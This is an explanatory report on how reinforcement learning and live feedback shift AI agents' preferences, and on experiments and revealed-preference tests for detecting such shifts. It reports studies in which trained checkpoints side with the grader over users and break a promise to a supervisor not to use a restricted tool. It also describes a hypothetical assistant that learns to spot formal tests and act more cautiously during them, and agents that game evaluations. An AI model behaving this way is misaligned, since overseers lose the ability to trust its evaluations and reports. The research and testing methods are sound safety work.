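Reinforcement learning, which Cursor uses to update Composer, works roughly like this:

1. The model attempts the same request several times. Because it samples its answers, it makes different choices.
2. A grader scores each attempt. The grader can be a program, another model or a user.
3. The training software subtracts the average score from each attempt's score. The result is the attempt's advantage, which is positive if the attempt did better than average.
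4. The software adjusts the weights to make attempts with positive advantages more likely and the others less likely.

The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) gives a formula for how much a behaviour gains from one batch of attempts:

change in log-weight = κη × π × Ā

Here π is the share of attempts that show the behaviour, Ā is their average advantage in standard deviations, and κη is a constant that depends on the training recipe. The log-weight serves as the score in the logit formula.

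Suppose users rate orders from Y one standard deviation higher than orders from X, on average, and κη is 1. The agent starts by placing 18% of its orders with Y. Since most orders go to X, the average rating is close to X's, which gives Y an advantage of 0.82 and X one of −0.18. Y's score therefore rises by 0.18 × 0.82 = 0.15, and X's falls by the same amount. Repeating this calculation gives:

| Batches of feedback | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 10 |
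|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Orders from Y | 18% | 23% | 30% | 40% | 51% | 63% | 90% |

An observer who fitted a logit model to these orders would find that X's lead of 1.5 points had turned into a lead of 2.2 points for Y. This looks like a change in utility, but the new gap doesn't measure how much better users think Y is. Their ratings stayed the same throughout, and after 100 batches Y's lead would be about 5 points. The gap depends on how long the training has run as well as on the ratings. (Developers often limit this growth by penalising the model for moving too far from its starting point.)

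Once a gradual learner knew how users rate the two suppliers, it would have nothing to learn from further ratings, and its estimates would stop moving. The trained agent keeps moving towards Y, and an outsider who knows the ratings can predict this, so its utilities don't have the martingale property.

The ratings also don't determine what the model learns. It could buy more from Y because it has lowered its estimate of X's punctuality, gives less weight to price or has changed its estimate of what users want. If the software always lists Y second, the model could have just learned to pick the second option. Each of these changes would earn the same ratings but lead to different choices from other menus.

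### Common choices gain the most

Rare choices spread slowly because the gain depends on how often the agent already makes them. If only 1% of orders had gone to Y at the start, Y would have needed more than 50 batches to reach half of the orders, compared with four in the example. An option that the agent never tries earns no reward. Mistakes could also be hard to reverse, since an agent that has almost stopped buying from X will get little feedback about X even if X improves.

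Feedback can even create a preference between two options that users rate equally. Suppose the agent places 50% of its orders with X, 40% with Y and 10% with Z, and users rate Y and Z equally, one standard deviation above X. Y appears in four times as many attempts as Z, so it gains four times as much log-weight in the first batch. After ten batches, Y gets 86% of the orders and Z gets 7%, so the odds of choosing Y over Z have risen from 4:1 to about 12:1. The research group Geodesic describes such rich-get-richer dynamics in *toy models of initialisation effects on rl dynamics*, and notes that training on reward can amplify habits that don't affect the reward.

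In a real network, rewarding one response also affects others. *All Work And No Play Makes Jack a Dull Boy* (2026) derives an equation in which a response's probability changes in proportion to its current probability. An extra term accounts for how much rewarding one response influences another, including responses to different requests. Ratings of the purchasing agent's machine-part orders could therefore change how it buys office chairs.

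The *Beam Model Technical Report* describes supervised fine-tuning, in which the model first learns from example answers, as a good guide to which safety-related behaviours will appear later. But reinforcement learning can greatly change how common those behaviours are. Combining a behaviour's starting frequency with its advantage under the reward gave more accurate predictions.

### Customers can select agents without changing them

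Orders can shift towards Y even if no agent's weights change. *Alignment by Socialization* (2026) points out that customers give the next job to the copy that completed the last one, and that platforms cut off copies that break rules.

Suppose 1,000 copies of the purchasing agent have different notes, and half of them buy from X and half from Y. Each month customers keep 90% of the copies that buy from Y and 70% of those that buy from X, and replace the rest with duplicates of the copies they kept. After five months, 78% of the copies buy from Y, although none has changed its preference. An observer who sees only the monthly totals could mistake this for learning, but tracking individual copies would reveal the mistake.

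### Installing an attitude to risk

Buchanan and Foster, whose estimates of risk aversion appeared earlier, also tested whether training could give a model a chosen preference. They fine-tuned Llama 3.1 8B towards a risk-aversion parameter β of either 0.0001, which is almost risk-neutral, or 0.0045. For each training menu, they calculated how likely an agent with the target utility would be to pick each portfolio, then adjusted the weights to reduce the squared difference between the model's log-odds and the agent's. Unlike the reward in the earlier example, this method has a natural stopping point, which it reaches when the odds match.

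The paper estimates β at 0.000087 and 0.00456 on menus the model hadn't seen, and reports that both targets fall within the 95% confidence intervals. Intervals computed from the printed standard errors don't contain both targets, but the misses are too small to matter in practice.

The training also made the model's choices much less noisy. The table illustrates this with the earlier pair of portfolios, one with a 12% return and a 25% standard deviation, the other with 8% and 10%. It shows how often the fitted formula predicts that each version will pick the riskier portfolio. The last column combines the version's new β with the original model's noise level.

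| Version of Llama 3.1 8B | Estimated β | Picks the riskier portfolio | With the original noise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.009 | 49% | 49% |
| Trained towards 0.0001 | 0.000087 | 98% | 54% |
| Trained towards 0.0045 | 0.00456 | 71% | 51% |

For this pair, most of the shift comes from reduced noise, so an observer who saw only the jump from 49% to 98% could greatly overestimate how much the model's attitude to risk changed. The training also nearly eliminated position bias, raising the score for treating identical portfolios equally from 0.84 to 0.99 in both trained versions.

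This is strong evidence that weight updates can install a specific preference, at least in a small model that chooses between portfolios without reasoning first. Buchanan and Foster leave open whether the preferences they measured carry over to other kinds of decisions or persist when the model reasons for longer.

### Siding with the grader

A model trained on rewards may learn to pursue what its users want, or to do whatever it predicts the grader will reward. The two produce the same choices as long as the grader rewards what users want.

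Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, tested whether models follow the grader's preferences or the users' by putting the two in conflict. They used saved versions (checkpoints) from a reinforcement learning run of OpenAI's o3 that included no safety training. They fine-tuned one copy of each checkpoint on thousands of invented documents, such as memos and news articles, in which the grader preferred one coding style and users preferred another. They trained a second copy on documents with the two preferences swapped. If the copies then wrote code in different styles, the difference showed whose preference they followed.

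The researchers first tried telling models about only one party's preference, but the models tended to infer that other parties wanted the same thing. A purchasing agent that learned only that its grader likes Y might similarly buy from Y because it assumed the company liked Y too.

Across 14 coding tests, later checkpoints sided more with the grader against users, OpenAI's leadership and an invented European law. Choices between two of those other parties changed comparatively little during training.

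In another test, the model had to promise a supervisor not to use a restricted tool, and then found that it could complete the task only by breaking its promise. The table shows how often it broke the promise.

| Checkpoint | Documents say the grader rewards finishing the task | Documents say the grader rewards honesty |
|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% |
| Late | 87% | 9% |

The gap grew from 16 to 78 percentage points. Both checkpoints had been given the same claims, so training seems to have increased the weight the model put on the grader's approval. Alternatively, the late checkpoint may have been better at absorbing or applying the documents. The smaller changes in conflicts that didn't involve the grader count against this explanation, though they come from the coding-style tests. The gaps are more informative than the rates themselves, because the documents seem to have made honesty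 more salient whichever side the grader took in them.

Højmark and colleagues checked the method on models trained to please a known party, and it identified the right party every time on short programming tasks. They also tested a version of OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b that other researchers had trained to cheat on tests. That version shifted towards the grader by an average of 86 points, compared with 33 for the original.

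vigji (2026), in *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?*, tried the method on Olmo 3, an open model with published checkpoints from before and after reinforcement learning, and did not find the effect. Olmo 3 and o3 differ in too many ways for this result to show what caused the effect in o3.

### Which habits spread, and how far

*Physics of RL* uses a mathematical toy model to offer a possible reason why some training favours reward-seeking. Suppose 1,000 training batches are divided equally among several kinds of task. With ten kinds, a trick that works on only one of them is reinforced in 100 batches. With 100 kinds, it is reinforced in only ten. Reward-seeking, or working out what the grader will reward, can help with every kind of task, so it can be reinforced in up to 1,000 batches in both cases. In the model, with enough variety, reward-seeking overtakes the narrower tricks even if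 it is very rare at first.

Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026), written with researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic and Redwood Research, introduces a more general framework for measuring which training pressures make a trait more common. It is meant to let researchers test claims about how traits spread that have so far been supported mostly by qualitative arguments. The team tested it on several models and training methods.

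Desirable traits can generalise too. Jagadeesh, Arora and colleagues (2026), in *Reinforcement learning towards broadly and persistently beneficial models*, rewarded traits such as truthfulness, fairness and awareness of risk in realistic situations from health, science and education. The trained models did better on dozens of tests of aligned behaviour, including tests in areas outside the training data, and the gains persisted under adversarial pressure from users.

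In *Beneficial Trait RL*, Samyani and Jozdien (2026) reproduced the main results with GPT-OSS-20B after 100 training steps of 512 attempts each. Two other models improved much less. The researchers suggest that their synthetic training data wasn't good enough for those models, or that newer models had less room to improve.

A reward can change a model's behavior well beyond the choices that earned it, but how far depends on the model and the data. Someone who retested the purchasing agent only on its choice of suppliers could miss a change in how honestly it reports its spending.

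### Training before release and learning in use

In all the experiments above, developers or researchers did the training before anyone used the resulting model. Buchanan and Foster didn't use feedback, and Højmark and colleagues studied saved versions from a training run inside OpenAI. None of the experiments tracked a deployed system while its users' reactions changed its weights.

Cursor updates Composer from live use, but its published comparison measured user satisfaction rather than Composer's preferences. The closest evidence of a change in preference is from the period when Composer began to ask questions instead of making risky edits. This shows that live rewards can change which action a system picks, but not whether the system's ranking of outcomes changed or it had only found a way to avoid bad scores.

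Live feedback also differs from a laboratory grader's. Users may tire of rating orders, or may rate a cheap order highly before they learn that it will arrive late. As the agent's choices change, different customers may keep using it. A formula that assumes a constant advantage would then wrongly predict how the agent's choices change.

### How long does an evaluation stay valid?

Before a model's release, evaluators may test whether it refuses dangerous requests or helps with cyberattacks. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative argues that these results are informative only because people later use the same model that evaluators tested. If the model keeps learning after release, the results describe a version that people no longer use.

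It illustrates this with an imaginary coding assistant called CodeBot, whose behaviour can change without an attacker. CodeBot learns from legitimate security researchers and becomes better at exploiting software flaws. Users who object to its refusals usually turn out to have good reasons, so it learns to refuse less often. It may also learn to recognise formal tests and behave more cautiously during them.

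The reward formula shows how quickly refusals could erode. Suppose CodeBot complies with a certain kind of risky request 5% of the time, and users rate compliance one standard deviation above refusal. With the same learning constant as before, it would comply more than half the time after 14 batches. Even if all the users giving these ratings were honest professionals, CodeBot would also become more willing to help someone who wasn't.

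CodeBot could also lose its safety training without anyone intending it, because neural networks tend to overwrite old skills as they learn new ones, and the weights that produce refusals aren't separate from the rest. After an accident, investigators might not be able to tell whether the original training or later learning caused it.

The argument is sound for a system that changes after every conversation, but Composer changes less often. Cursor releases a new fixed version about every five hours, so a test result remains valid for that version. However, a thorough safety evaluation may take longer than that. In January 2026, the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative itself thought that continual learning at scale was still some way off for the most capable models.

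### Re-testing, limits on updates and readable memory

Developers could test more often, for example by repeating the evaluation whenever the model has drifted too far from the version that passed. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative proposes such limits on drift, along with logs of what the model learned and continuous monitoring by regulators. It also warns that if constant testing puts the tests into the training data, the model may learn to pass them without becoming safer. Developers can reduce this risk by keeping test conversations out of the training data.

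Even a well-hidden test may miss a change in why the model behaves a certain way. A checkpoint that keeps its promises because it values honesty would get the same score as one that keeps them because it expects a grader to reward honesty. A drift bound based on that score would not reflect the difference. To detect it, the tester would have to include situations in which the two motives lead to different choices.

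Evaluators could instead look inside the model. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative suggests checking after each update whether the internal features that produce refusals are still there, but says mature tools for this don't yet exist. There has been some progress on related problems. According to Højmark and colleagues, Anthropic used a monitor that reads a model's internal activations and found signs that Claude Opus 4.8 was aware of the grader in about 5% of sampled training episodes, even when the model hadn't mentioned grading.

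Developers can also restrict what an update changes, for instance by freezing the parts of the model responsible for safety and training only the rest. This makes updates easier to remove, but a small update can still have a large effect on the model's choices. Højmark and colleagues instilled the beliefs they had invented by training a small set of added weights, and these were enough to determine whether the late checkpoint usually kept or usually broke its promise.

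The most cautious option is to freeze all the weights and let the system learn only through notes that people can read and delete. If the purchasing agent stores "X has been late three times" in a file, a manager can check the claim against the delivery record, and an evaluator can test the same model with and without the note. But an old evaluation may not still apply, even if the weights are frozen. In the experiment by Dabas and colleagues, notes about a user's private life were enough to make agents choose worse tool settings. An evaluation of the purchasing agent with an empty memory would therefore be weak evidence of how it behaves after six months of notes.

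## How can one test whether a deployed system's preferences have changed?

Suppose a company notices in June that its purchasing agent has switched from X to Y. If the company saved a copy of the agent in March, including its notes and instructions, it can offer both versions the same sets of options many times. A large difference between their choices rules out noise. The company can then swap one part at a time between the versions. If the June agent goes back to X when it gets the March notes, the later notes caused the switch.

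This still doesn't show whether the notes changed the agent's beliefs, its tastes or its view of what the company wants. To find out, the company has to control what the agent experiences.

### The experiment

1. Choose one model version, and keep its temperature, instructions and tools the same throughout.
2. Save the agent, including its notes, and make several hundred copies for each group.
3. Assign each copy a history at random. One group gets twelve weeks of delivery records in which X is often late, and another gets records in which X is usually on time.
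4. Add two control groups. One gets a log of the same length about something irrelevant, such as electricity meter readings, and the other gets no log.
5. Offer every copy the same menus, with the options in random order. Use a fresh branch of the copy for each menu, so that one answer can't affect the next.
6. Carry out the choices.

The irrelevant log controls for length, which can affect behaviour on its own. In the trading simulations of Menon and colleagues, most models drifted further from their goals over 32 steps than over 16. *When Users Change Their Minds* (2026) also controlled for length. In its main experiment, users changed their requirements during a conversation. In the control, users gave their final requirements at the start and then sent the same number of messages confirming that nothing had changed. The models did much better in the control on most kinds of task, so length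 explained little of their difficulty with changing requirements.

*Set-shifting Behavioral Test for Harnessed Agents* (Ye, 2026) is the closest precedent for the whole design. Four models did scheduling tasks with three groups of equivalent tools, and only one group was reliable at a time. At two points, Ye split each run into three branches, in which the reliable group stayed the same, changed to one that had been reliable before, or changed to a new one. Compared with no change, either change lowered DeepSeek V4 Pro's score for using the reliable tools by about 0.4 on a 0-to-1 scale.

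Ye's experiment measured how well agents adapt, not what they prefer. When Ye told GPT-5.5 to reuse whatever had just worked and to switch after a failure, its score rose from 0.14 to 0.86. An agent that keeps using an old supplier may similarly be following a routine that a one-sentence instruction could change.

Carrying out well over a thousand test orders would be expensive. Wang and colleagues kept costs down by stopping the longer assignments after 300 tokens, without telling the models about this limit before they chose. The company could likewise let each order go through its software and then cancel it, as long as that copy of the system makes no further choices.

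### Which comparison separates which explanation?

Some of the menus should offer the earlier choice between a punctual, expensive delivery and a late, cheap one, both guaranteed, because beliefs about X don't affect that choice. The copies should also make some choices for a new company they know nothing about.

| Explanation | What to compare | Expected result |
|---|---|---|
| Noise | Two groups with the same kind of history | They differ as much as groups with different histories do |
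| Length of the log | Irrelevant log and no log | The groups differ |
| Selection | Copies that chose their own past orders, and copies that were given those orders | Past orders predict the next choice only for the copies that chose them |
| Beliefs about X | Logs with X late and X on time | The groups differ on {X, Y} but not on guaranteed deliveries |
| View of what the company wants | The same two logs | The groups differ on guaranteed deliveries, but only for the old company |
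| Taste | The same two logs | The groups differ on guaranteed deliveries for both companies |

The last two rows are correct only if the logs don't include what a late part costs the company and the agent doesn't assume that the new company is like the old one.

Testing for selection requires copies with lasting differences, like the earlier ones whose notes favoured either low costs or punctuality. Each copy that chooses its own orders is paired with a randomly chosen copy that receives the same orders and delivery reports without choosing them. *Prior Action Control Causally Alters Language-Model Plasticity* (2026) paired copies of a model in a similar way. Both copies got the same rewards in the same order, but only one copy's rewards depended on its answers, so any difference in how quickly they learned afterwards must come from having had control.

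The test should include some menus where the agent initially picks Y more often than the alternative and some where it picks Y less often, so that a change in preference can be distinguished from a change in noise. If the agent has only become less random, Y's share may rise from 60% to 70% on one menu, but it should fall from 40% to 30% on another.

Varying the amount of history also helps. *Why LLM Agents Favor Their Group* (2026) tested how strongly past interactions made agents favour their own group after 0, 2, 5, 10 and 20 rounds. The effect grew steadily overall, but two models reached their maximum after two rounds and others were still changing after ten. A test with only one length of history could miss these differences. Rewording the prompt also changed the size of the effect by about 2 units in either direction, which is large compared with the effect of only about 7 in those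 two models.

### How many runs?

Suppose Y's share of the choices is 60% in one group and 70% in the other. The researcher wants a 5% risk of reporting a difference when there is none (the significance level) and an 80% chance of detecting this one (the power). The number of independent runs needed in each group is

[1.96 × √(2 × 0.65 × 0.35) + 0.84 × √(0.6 × 0.4 + 0.7 × 0.3)]² / 0.1² ≈ 356

Here 0.65 is the average of the two shares, 1.96 comes from the significance level and 0.84 from the power. The four groups therefore need 1,424 runs in total. Smaller differences take many more runs to detect. Telling 60% from 65% takes about 1,470 runs per group, compared with 82 for telling 60% from 80%.

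Showing that a preference has *not* changed is harder. If both groups of 356 choose guaranteed punctuality equally often, the 95% confidence interval for the difference still extends about seven percentage points on either side of zero. That may be precise enough for the company, but readers couldn't tell how wide the interval was from a report that said only "no significant difference".

Detecting rare choices also takes many runs. According to Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, if a model does something harmful in 1% of trials, a test needs 299 independent trials to keep the chance of never observing it below 5%. The same calculation applies to an agent that occasionally orders from an unapproved supplier.

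Comparing more groups and menus makes it more likely that some difference will appear by chance. Ten independent comparisons at the 5% level have a 40% chance of at least one false alarm. *A validity-guided workflow for robust large language model research in psychology* (2025) recommends deciding in advance which comparisons count and how to correct for their number. Dividing the 5% equally among ten comparisons would raise the number of runs needed per group from 356 to about 600.

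### Repeated draws from one history

It's tempting to write ten logs for each group and draw 36 choices from each, which gives 360 choices. But choices that follow the same log tend to be alike. If ρ is the share of the variation in choices that comes from differences between logs, m choices from one log are worth only

m / [1 + (m − 1)ρ]

independent choices. With ρ = 0.1, the 36 choices are worth 8, so each group has the equivalent of 80 runs, not 360. An analysis that ignores this will report a difference about 36% of the time when the two kinds of history have the same effect, instead of 5%. More draws won't solve the problem, because the value of each log can never exceed 1/ρ. Ten logs are worth at most 100 runs, however many choices the researcher collects.

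These losses are large in practice. Qiu (2026), in *How Many Sources, Not Just How Many Problems*, measured a small model's accuracy on sets of 100 maths problems. The standard deviation of the score across sets was 2.7 percentage points when every problem came from a different template, and 9.2 points when the problems came from only ten templates. With ten templates, ordinary 95% confidence intervals contained the model's true accuracy only about half the time. *Quantifying and Correcting Measurement Error in LLM-Generated Classifications* (2025) found that ten ratings of the same item by one model were worth between one and two independent ratings.

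Agents can be just as repetitive. Ye's branching produced nine endings from each of 16 starting runs, or 144 per model. But DeepSeek V4 Pro usually settled on a group of tools early and kept using it in every branch, so its 144 endings contain much less information than 144 separate runs would. Ye handled this well by comparing branches of the same run with each other.

The simplest solution is to give every copy its own log and count one choice per menu. If writing that many logs takes too much work, the researcher can estimate ρ in a small pilot and use it to plan the study. Standard corrections for grouped data work poorly with few groups, and *GYROval* (2026) cites about 50 groups as the usual minimum.

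If the company only wants to know whether its saved June agent prefers Y more than its saved March agent did, it can sample those two agents repeatedly. *From Prompts to Constructs* (2025) points out that answers from fresh conversations may be independent draws from one model's output, although they aren't like answers from different people. To learn how late deliveries affect such an agent in general, the company needs many different logs.

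### When only the purchases survive

Often nobody saved the March agent. Economists have developed tests that need only a record of prices and purchases and make no assumption about the formula for utility. They work best when the agent divides a budget among several goods, so suppose it buys parts from both suppliers each month:

| | Price of X | Price of Y | Parts from X | Parts from Y | Total |
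|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| March | $150 | $100 | 4 | 2 | $800 |
| June | $100 | $150 | 2 | 4 | $800 |

In March, the agent could have bought June's basket for $700 and had $100 left, so it must have preferred March's basket. In June, it could have bought March's basket for $700, so by the same reasoning it must have preferred June's. If more parts are always better, no single ranking of baskets explains both purchases.

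Afriat's theorem, proved in 1967, extends this check to any number of periods. A set of purchases fits some fixed utility function exactly when it contains no such contradiction, however long the chain, a condition economists call the generalized axiom of revealed preference. For example, if the agent chose basket A when it could afford B, and B when it could afford C, then it must not have chosen C when A cost strictly less.

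The theorem also turns the question into arithmetic. The purchases are consistent if we can find a utility for each basket and a positive value of a dollar for each month that satisfy a set of inequalities. In the example, with a and b as the value of a dollar in March and June, they are:

- utility of June's basket ≤ utility of March's basket − 100a
- utility of March's basket ≤ utility of June's basket − 100b

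Adding them gives 0 ≤ −100(a + b), which is impossible. A computer can check the inequalities with a linear programme or search directly for contradictory chains (Krishnamurthy, 2025, *Inverse Reinforcement Learning using Revealed Preferences and Passive Stochastic Optimization*).

A contradiction can appear even if the agent's preferences haven't changed. The agent may have learned that supplier X is often late, or it may have sampled an unusual basket by chance. Offering guaranteed delivery dates in place of the suppliers would keep beliefs about X's reliability from affecting the choice. To measure how often chance alone produces contradictions, the researcher can run the same test on copies of an agent that isn't learning.

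### How large a change in taste?

In *Prices versus preferences*, Adams, Blundell and colleagues (2015) look for the smallest change in taste that would explain the data. They add a term to the utility function that raises or lowers the value of each extra unit of one good, and let this term vary from period to period. They then use a quadratic programme to find, among the values of the term that satisfy Afriat's inequalities, those with the smallest sum of squares.

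We can do a simple version by hand if we assume that a dollar is worth the same to the agent in both months. The agent gave up $100 in March to have March's basket instead of June's, and gave up $100 in June to have June's basket instead of March's. The value of June's basket relative to March's must therefore have risen by at least $200. June's basket has two more parts from Y than March's, so if only the taste for Y changed, each part from Y became worth at least $100 more.

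The size of the change in taste matters, because some change can almost always explain the agent's orders. Adams and colleagues prove that a change in taste for a single good can explain any record in which the quantity of that good is different in every period.

The method can also miss a change. If the June budget had been $1,600 and the agent had bought four parts from X and eight from Y, its purchases would have shifted towards Y just as much. But that basket would have cost $1,400 in March, when the agent had only $800, so buying it in June would not contradict March's choice. Adams and colleagues avoid this by evaluating each period's purchases at a budget that just covers the previous period's basket. For the purchasing agent, that would be $700 in June. Any June basket with more than two parts from Y would then contradict March's choice.

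They applied the method to British tobacco spending from 1980 to 2000. Rising prices alone couldn't explain the fall in smoking in any of the six groups they studied. Among light and moderate smokers, tastes shifted further from tobacco in the more educated group. But the share of people who believed smoking causes heart disease rose from 26% in 1984 to 81% in 1996. So part of the change in taste the method measures may be a change in belief, and the same would be true for a purchasing agent.

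### When did it change?

If the preference changed suddenly, one may be able to identify the cause from the date. Aprem and Krishnamurthy (2016), in *Utility Change Point Detection in Online Social Media*, assume that the agent has one utility function up to an unknown date and that some goods become more valuable to it afterwards. For each possible date, they calculate how much they would have to relax Afriat's inequalities to fit the data, and they choose the date that requires the least relaxation. In simulations with noise, this did about as well as a standard method that is given both utility functions in advance.

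Researchers tested a method for dating changes in preferences on a 2005 Yahoo game in which players traded shares in technologies according to how often people searched for them. For Wi-Fi and its rival WiMAX, a single utility function fitted the trades from 1 to 17 April but not those for the whole month. The method dated the change to 18 April, right after Intel announced a WiMAX chip. A company could compare such a date with the days on which its agent's model, instructions or notes changed. But the method always produces a best date, even when nothing has changed, so the company should also run it on records from an unchanging agent for comparison.

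A learning agent's preferences may change gradually rather than on a single date. Hüyük, Jarrett and van der Schaar (2021), in *Inverse Contextual Bandits*, use only the available options and the choices made to infer how a decision-maker's beliefs about the importance of each feature of an option changed over time. Their model assumes that the decision-maker chooses according to these beliefs and revises them after seeing results. One version assumes that the revisions follow Bayes' rule, and another assumes only that beliefs tend to change smoothly.

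They used the smooth version on American liver transplants and found that INR, a measure of blood clotting, was the least important of eight features in 2000 but much more important by 2010. This fits the introduction in 2002 of a scoring system that gives INR a lot of weight. The method was not given any information about this system.

In simulations, where the true beliefs were known, the Bayesian version had about half the error of a method that assumed fixed preferences, provided the agent followed Bayes' rule. The smooth version did better when the agent learned everything at once. Cutting the record into five periods and analysing each separately was worse than assuming nothing had changed, because each period had too little data. So a company that estimates its agent's preferences separately each quarter may mostly be measuring noise.

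Hüyük and colleagues say that their method describes how an agent is effectively behaving and doesn't identify its real intentions. The method could show that punctuality began to matter more to the purchasing agent in May. The experiment would have to determine whether the agent's taste changed or it formed a new view of what the company wants.

### What can defeat the test?

**The model may change without notice.** If a provider updates the weights behind a model's name, a comparison between March and June will measure the effects of the update as well as those of the agent's experience. The experiment is safer because all its groups can run at the same time, in random order, so an update affects them equally. The company can also repeat a fixed set of questions every day and look for a sudden change in the answers. Using an open-weight model avoids the problem.

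**The agent may have memory that the tester doesn't know about.** Copies that share an account may read each other's notes, in which case they aren't independent, and the group meant to have no log may have one. *Layered Mutability* (2026) describes a useful check. It let an agent build up memories under an edited description of itself, restored the original description but kept the memories, and tested whether the agent's behaviour returned to normal. A tester can also tell one copy about an invented supplier and see whether the others mention it.

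**The agent may recognise the test.** It might then choose whatever it thinks the tester wants, in every group, which would hide a real difference. Kaur notes that if a model adopts a single strategy once it detects a test, more trials add little, because they all reflect that strategy. Chen, Hansen and Lu, in *AI Governance Grounded in Experimental Economics*, compare such behaviour to the devices that let cars cheat on emissions tests. They recommend drawing the payoffs and wording from a very large set of variations. They also point out that an agent that chooses fairly whatever the payoffs reveals that it is gaming the test, since real preferences should respond to payoffs. For the purchasing agent, the tester could mix test menus with ordinary orders and check whether the choices still respond to price.

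**There may be too few menus.** With only one menu, the tester can't make all the comparisons described above. With more menus, the tester can also compare the groups' distances from the nearest random utility model, as Chang and colleagues did for two AI models. Lotteries over menus would test linearity. A tester who controls the prices should pick ones at which a change in taste would produce a contradiction.

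### What should a report of the test state?

Someone who reads the report should be able to repeat the test and see which explanations it ruled out. The report should give:

- the exact model version, the dates of the runs, the temperature, the instructions and the tools;
- what the agent remembered at the start, and how the tester kept the copies separate;
- how the tester wrote and assigned the histories, how many independent ones there were, and how many choices followed each one;
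- every menu, how the tester ordered the options, and what happened after a choice;
- the choice shares and confidence intervals for every group and menu, including the controls;
- the analysis planned in advance, and any departures from it;
- any signs that the agent recognised the test.

The conclusion should claim only what the comparisons support. For example, it might read, "Twelve weeks of late deliveries raised Y's share from 60% to 70%. Choices between guaranteed deliveries changed by less than seven points, so most of the effect probably came from beliefs about X."

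Chen and colleagues propose that a certificate based on such a test expire when the model, instructions, tools or area of use changes. An agent that writes its own notes can change even if all of these stay the same, so the test report should also state how much new memory the agent may accumulate before it needs retesting.
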